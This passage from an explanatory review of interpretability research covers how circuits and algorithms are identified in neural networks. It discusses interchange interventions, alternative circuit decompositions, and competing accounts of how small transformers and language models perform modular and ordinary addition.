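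This may also explain why edits work in layers where tracing finds nothing. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit could override a fact through a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They note that the third unit in the small network, which obviously carries the number, fails the same check. Swapping along it changes the output from 1 to 5, but if we remove the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, the swap changes the output only to 1.8. They also regard the result in GPT-2 as a failed search, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the score difference, since three components that each halved it could together reverse the answer. But halving the difference can be trivial. For example,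 lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference without changing its choice.

Wu and colleagues are right about the small network. One could redescribe its hidden layer so that the supposedly illusory direction carries the number, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. But in GPT-2, such a redescription would have to combine the MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate components. The comparison with the whole block is also better evidence than the disputed check. If a block normally passes on the position of a name, swapping its entire state should have some effect in the expected direction, unless other parts of the block cancel it.

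### Several decompositions of one network

A correct prediction about a swap supports a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses would have predicted the result incorrectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival hypotheses in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

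Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons of each could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. A search in the other direction started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to align them with the network at an IIA of 100%, with at least one for each algorithm.

One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes "X or Y" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "X and Y" with a cut-off of 1.5. Some of these readings arise only because graded activations are forced into gates, since "counts the ones" describes the neuron without a cut-off. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out a wrong reading. When the team trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to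 four.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Having several explanations matters to someone who wants to know which steps the network takes, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

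A related problem has appeared in language models of practical size. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary, and it opens especially wide at boundaries such as the start of the text. In the largest Mamba-2 model they tested, ablating 254 heads whose gates responded specifically to the start badly damaged the predictions that followed. Ablating another set, chosen for high activation, did at least as much damage, though the two sets shared only 13 heads.

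Two almost separate sets can both be necessary and still belong to one circuit, because a circuit can fail when either of two parts is removed. The result shows that ablation alone cannot identify either set as *the* location of the function. Jiang and Zhang also found that altering the gate signal, the activation they had used to pick the heads, changed the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. (A loss 1 nat higher means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability.) The gate signal led them to important heads, but most of those heads' effect on the loss did not depend on it. Other heads responded to the start of the text and to line breaks in nearly the same way, but ablating them did not have the same effects. In the older Mamba-1 models, where each channel has its own gate, how selectively a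 unit responded was a better guide to its causal role.

### Any algorithm in any network

The alignments so far used neurons or straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can take any form, provided that it is reversible. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

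- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always leave different states in each layer.
- Each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain the result. If every state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute whatever any algorithm would have computed from that input. If at least one state leads to each output, the map can then select a state that produces the algorithm's output. The map therefore does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

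Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. In Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, they tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

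### Restrictions that restore the test

Limiting the map makes it possible for the test to fail. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the fit in the 410-million-parameter model improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But a linear map can miss information that a network uses in a non-linear form, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much complexity to allow. They can at least report the accuracy for maps of increasing complexity and run the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network fits equally well, the accuracy is not evidence about what the trained one learned.

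Researchers can also fix the parts in advance, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron applies its own non-linear function, so researchers cannot freely mix neurons without changing what the block computes. They can freely mix the numbers that a block writes to the residual stream, and circuits built from those numbers needed about 100 times as many parts as circuits built from neurons.

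For subject-verb agreement, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb when everything outside a circuit of about 200 neurons was ablated, and lost almost all of it when only the circuit was ablated. The second result makes it unlikely that a separate set of neurons could produce the preference alone, at least under the same ablation. In a harder task, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. Attribution graphs apply a similar approach to features learned by an additional network.

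As a further safeguard, Wu and colleagues recommend learning an alignment from many inputs and testing it on others. A direction fitted to a single pair of prompts may only return the other prompt's answer, as copying the whole of P would.

The most demanding tests use inputs on which rival algorithms would behave differently, preferably inputs outside the set that suggested the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. A reader who follows the grammar still answers "Mary", but a model that discards repeated names should have trouble, because both names now appear twice. GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23.4% of these prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it preferred "John" in only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

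The errors support the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. However, the three-step algorithm does not explain why the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three quarters of the prompts. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arose in the original sentences. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model chooses between the names in that case.

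## Addition: the same components, different algorithms

Addition is a good task for finding out which procedure a network uses, because people know several ways to add and every sum has one right answer. Researchers began with small transformers that learn only modular addition, in which numbers return to 0 when they reach a fixed value called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

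### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually added the others correctly too.

The network turns each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency k and modulus P, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers using standard identities:

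cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally it scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score peaks at 1 for the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With a modulus of 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°. The numbers 10 and 3 become 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. But the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, nearly as high as the correct answer, so a little noise could change the result. Adding a second circle with k = 5, where each step is 150°, places neighbouring numbers far apart.

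| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No wrong answer now scores above 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies in this way. A sixth frequency was also strong in the network's initial representations of the numbers, but its later parts made little use of that frequency.

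The formula for the scores, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency described most of the activity, and replacing their activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores substantially hurt performance. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was mostly noise.

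For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the same network used a different procedure, memorising the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, it built the circular algorithm, although its loss on both training pairs and new pairs barely changed. The change was detectable because removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed performance on the training pairs, while a version of the network restricted to those frequencies began to improve.

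### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one. They compared two one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gave both numbers the same fixed weight. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers on circles.

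The Clock has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it copies from one token by a weight that can depend on another token. If the weights are fixed, attention can only add the two points together, which amounts to finding their midpoint.

The midpoint of two numbers on the circle is enough to find their sum. For modulus 12, the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies at 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of their sum, 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, which doubles to 390°, the same direction as 30°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can therefore determine the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint, which is why Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Pizza.

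Doubling the angle doesn't require multiplication either. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| roughly follows the cosine of the doubled angle. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

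| Sum, modulus 12 | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet. With an odd modulus such as 59, no pair is exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another, so the Pizza network needed several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it one circle and 91.4% when they left it three.

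The team used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance takes the scores for right answers and compares their variation among pairs with the same difference, a − b, with their variation among all pairs:

distance irrelevance = average standard deviation at a fixed difference ÷ standard deviation over all pairs

In the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same difference get the same score, so the ratio should be close to 0. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

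Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's representation affects the score in the same way as an identical change to the second. The two effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two points. They can differ in the Clock algorithm, where the effect of moving one point depends on the position of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

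A good fit to one formula is weaker evidence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, but the Clock formula explained about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, in artificial scores generated from each formula, the terms of either algorithm explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could therefore find a fairly good fit in a network that was using the Pizza algorithm.

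Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers on circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and they did not work out how those networks added.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By the theorem, for example, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

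The networks seem to use approximate remainders. A neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the right answer is the one in the groups picked out on every circle. If so, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in networks with both kinds of attention and in simpler networks without attention.

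Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They re-examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. For neurons with the same frequency, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to their ReLUs, and the inputs formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, the neurons' strongest responses also followed nearly the same pattern with both kinds of attention.

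This is strong evidence that the published Clock network mostly adds points, as the Pizza does. It doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical, and gradient symmetricity still separated them clearly in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' data. The statistical distance between them was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, on a scale where 0 means no difference and the most dissimilar designs scored about 1.3. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum, which suggests that attention does some multiplying. Such a signal could matter even if it explains little of the variance, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks.

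Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both place numbers on several circles and choose the answer that fits them all, so at that level they share an algorithm. In a more detailed description, they seem to differ in how much they rely on multiplication or absolute values.

The choice of variable can also hide an algorithm. When researchers plotted the activations of networks that had learned modular multiplication against the numbers being multiplied, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, so the researchers suspected a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple when each number is replaced with an exponent. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by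 7. Multiplying numbers therefore becomes adding exponents, and the network does this with a few frequencies.

### Finding arithmetic in a language model

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) looked for the parts involved, mainly in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They asked questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and patched activations between questions with different numbers.

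The largest effects came from the first MLP block at the number tokens and, at the final token, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLP blocks around layer 20. This suggested that attention brings the numbers to the final token, where the later MLP blocks produce the result.

Patching between 25 + 7 and 14 + 18 tests that interpretation, because both sums are 32. The swap should change nothing if a block passes on only the result, but should still have an effect if it passes on the numbers being added. MLP blocks in the second half of the model, at the final token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the results differed, and 4.4% when they were the same. The effect of attention did not change much. The pattern was similar in three other models.

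The later blocks mattered much less for other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. In layer 19, the 400 most important units for sums in digits and for sums in words overlapped by 50%. The overlap between arithmetic and factual recall was no greater than expected by chance.

Besides locating the function, these experiments show that the later blocks add information about the result. They don't show how the blocks obtain that information. The model could add by rotating numbers on circles, carrying digits from column to column, or looking up memorised sums.

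### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the neurons inside these blocks in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, focusing on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They first found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks with a faithfulness of 96% on arithmetic. In the middle and later blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

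The team then plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. This helps the model answer 226 − 68 = 158, but also slightly raises the scores of many wrong answers. Other neurons activated when one of the problem's two numbers was in a certain range, and passed this information to later layers.

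Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each make the right answer a little more likely, rather than with a single algorithm. They matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. That figure is somewhat generous, because they drew up the rules after looking at the neurons and required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and those that fitted the rule.

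They also tested the labels causally. For each type of rule, they ablated its neurons and compared the model's accuracy on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. They concluded from these experiments that the heuristics together explain most of the model's accuracy.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

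They found that the models represent a number as a position on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

A number's position on the line represents its size. The circle with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so position on it represents the last digit, and position on the circle with period 2 represents whether the number is even. The matrix C maps these nine values to a residual stream state.

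The test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on a sum with a different first number and patch in an approximation of the state for the correct first number. The measure was how much this raised the score of the correct answer.

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
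| Polynomial, nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable terms doesn't by itself explain the result. For some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal components, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

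Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add using the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices that represent the two numbers to the final token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for possible answers.

The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the Clock, because a helix for a + b is the result of adding, and the Pizza also produces a point at the angle of the sum. To tell the Clock from the Pizza in GPT-J, researchers would need something like Zhong and colleagues' measurements of how the score changes with each number.

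The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit numbers written in base 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as the months, which repeat after a fixed number of steps. So a language model does not necessarily use the small networks' solution for a task with the same structure.

### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a third account by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the sum. A parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both results, so the model doesn't need to carry a 1.

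They found these paths with an attribution graph, which represents the computation behind one answer as a network of features and their effects on each other.

1. They train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP block. It takes the same input and learns to produce the same output, but through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method, used a transcoder that covers all the layers together.
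2. They run one prompt and replace each MLP block with its transcoder. Transcoders are imperfect, so they add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the imitation. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the resulting replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt.
3. They hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another then becomes linear.
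4. They calculate each direct effect by multiplying the first feature's activation by the strength of its connection to the second, as set out in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).
5. They remove features with little influence on the answer, group similar ones, and label the groups.

Suppose a feature for "6 plus 9" receives a total input of 6. A feature for "first number ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5, so it supplies 2 × 1.5 = 3. A feature for "second number ends in 9" supplies 2, and the error term supplies the remaining 1. The graph therefore leaves one sixth of the input unexplained.

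Errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the input is error at every step, 0.9⁵ = 59% of the influence along a five-step path passes through features alone. Current methods give similar figures. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested several transcoders on 100 prompts. In the best graphs, about 90% of the input to features and answers, weighted by importance, came from other features or from the prompt, but 62% of the influence from prompt to answer avoided the error terms entirely.

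The error term makes the replacement model's answer match the original's even if the transcoder computes it differently. Researchers therefore check the graph by intervening on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. If they replaced the "6 plus 9" features with those for "6 plus 8", Claude should answer 94. If the answer were instead a completely different size, the two paths would not be separate. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why attention moved these digits to the final token.

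Some researchers avoid transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, following Arora and colleagues, then groups the neurons and describes each group automatically. This removes the transcoder's error, but the graphs still include only neurons whose influence exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The heuristic and helix accounts share two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the parallel-paths account comes from a different model. The three accounts are also based on measurements of different things.

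| Account | Models | Main evidence | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia, two Llama 3 models | Activation patterns of important neurons, and ablation of groups of them | Circuit keeps 96% of performance; 91% of top neurons fit a rule |
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B | Patching in fitted helices | Helix for one number has 86% of the effect of the whole state |
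| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graph and interventions | Single worked sum, with no comparable overall share |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the accounts. The 96% is a faithfulness score, which doesn't test whether the neurons' labels are correct. The 86% concerns how the model represents a number before adding it.

The same neurons could fit all three accounts. Let s be the sum, and suppose one neuron computes ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9). The cosine is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron responds only to sums that end in 5. Suppose another neuron computes ReLU(cos(2π(s − 95)/100) − 0.95). Among sums up to 100, it responds only to those from 90 to 100. Nikankin and colleagues' method would label these neurons as two heuristics. Each neuron also computes its output from a circle of the helix, and together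 they identify 95 by its last digit and approximate size.

The remaining disagreement is about how the model forms the sum. In the Clock algorithm, raising the first number by one should rotate each circle by the same angle whatever the second number is. Separately learned rules could work for some second numbers and fail for others. GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong, so researchers could check whether its errors depend on the second number in this way. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how these models do arithmetic as an open problem.

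### Dividing the weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a model uses the same weights for every sum. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for the mechanisms in the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes its aim as splitting a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters and are good candidates for its mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) gives four requirements:

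- The components must add up to the original weights.
- Researchers must be able to ablate any combination of inactive components without changing the output.
- Each component should be as simple as possible. The basic pieces read one direction in their input and write one direction in their output.
- Each input should use as few components as possible.

A second network, trained at the same time, learns which components each input needs. "Active" here means that a component affects the output, regardless of its signal strength, so the method would not overlook the unit with the weak signal in the rescaled adding network.

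The weights alone don't determine how to split them into components. For example, a layer that copies two numbers, x and y, could be split into one component that copies x and another that copies y. It could also be split into one component that writes the average of x and y to both outputs and another that adds half of x − y to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both pairs add up to the same weights.

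The inputs can determine which of the two splits is simpler. If the layer only receives pairs such as (5, 0) and (0, 5), the first split uses one component for each input, while the second uses both. If it receives pairs such as (5, 5) and (5, −5), the second split is simpler. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) raises this problem and decomposes the weights and activations together, so that each weight component reads and writes features that actually occur.

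So far, researchers have applied parameter decomposition mostly to small models. They started with toy networks and later decomposed a four-block transformer with 28 million parameters, excluding embeddings. GPT-J has about 200 times as many. *Weights Read and Write Features* also recovered a version of the indirect-object circuit made of weight components, so the method's results can be related to earlier findings about attention heads.

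*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms* describes a method that needs less computing because it looks only for components that process a chosen set of data. Applying it to sums could help settle the dispute over addition. Finding a small group of components used for every sum would support a general procedure such as the Clock, while finding components each used only for certain ranges or digits would support a bag of heuristics.
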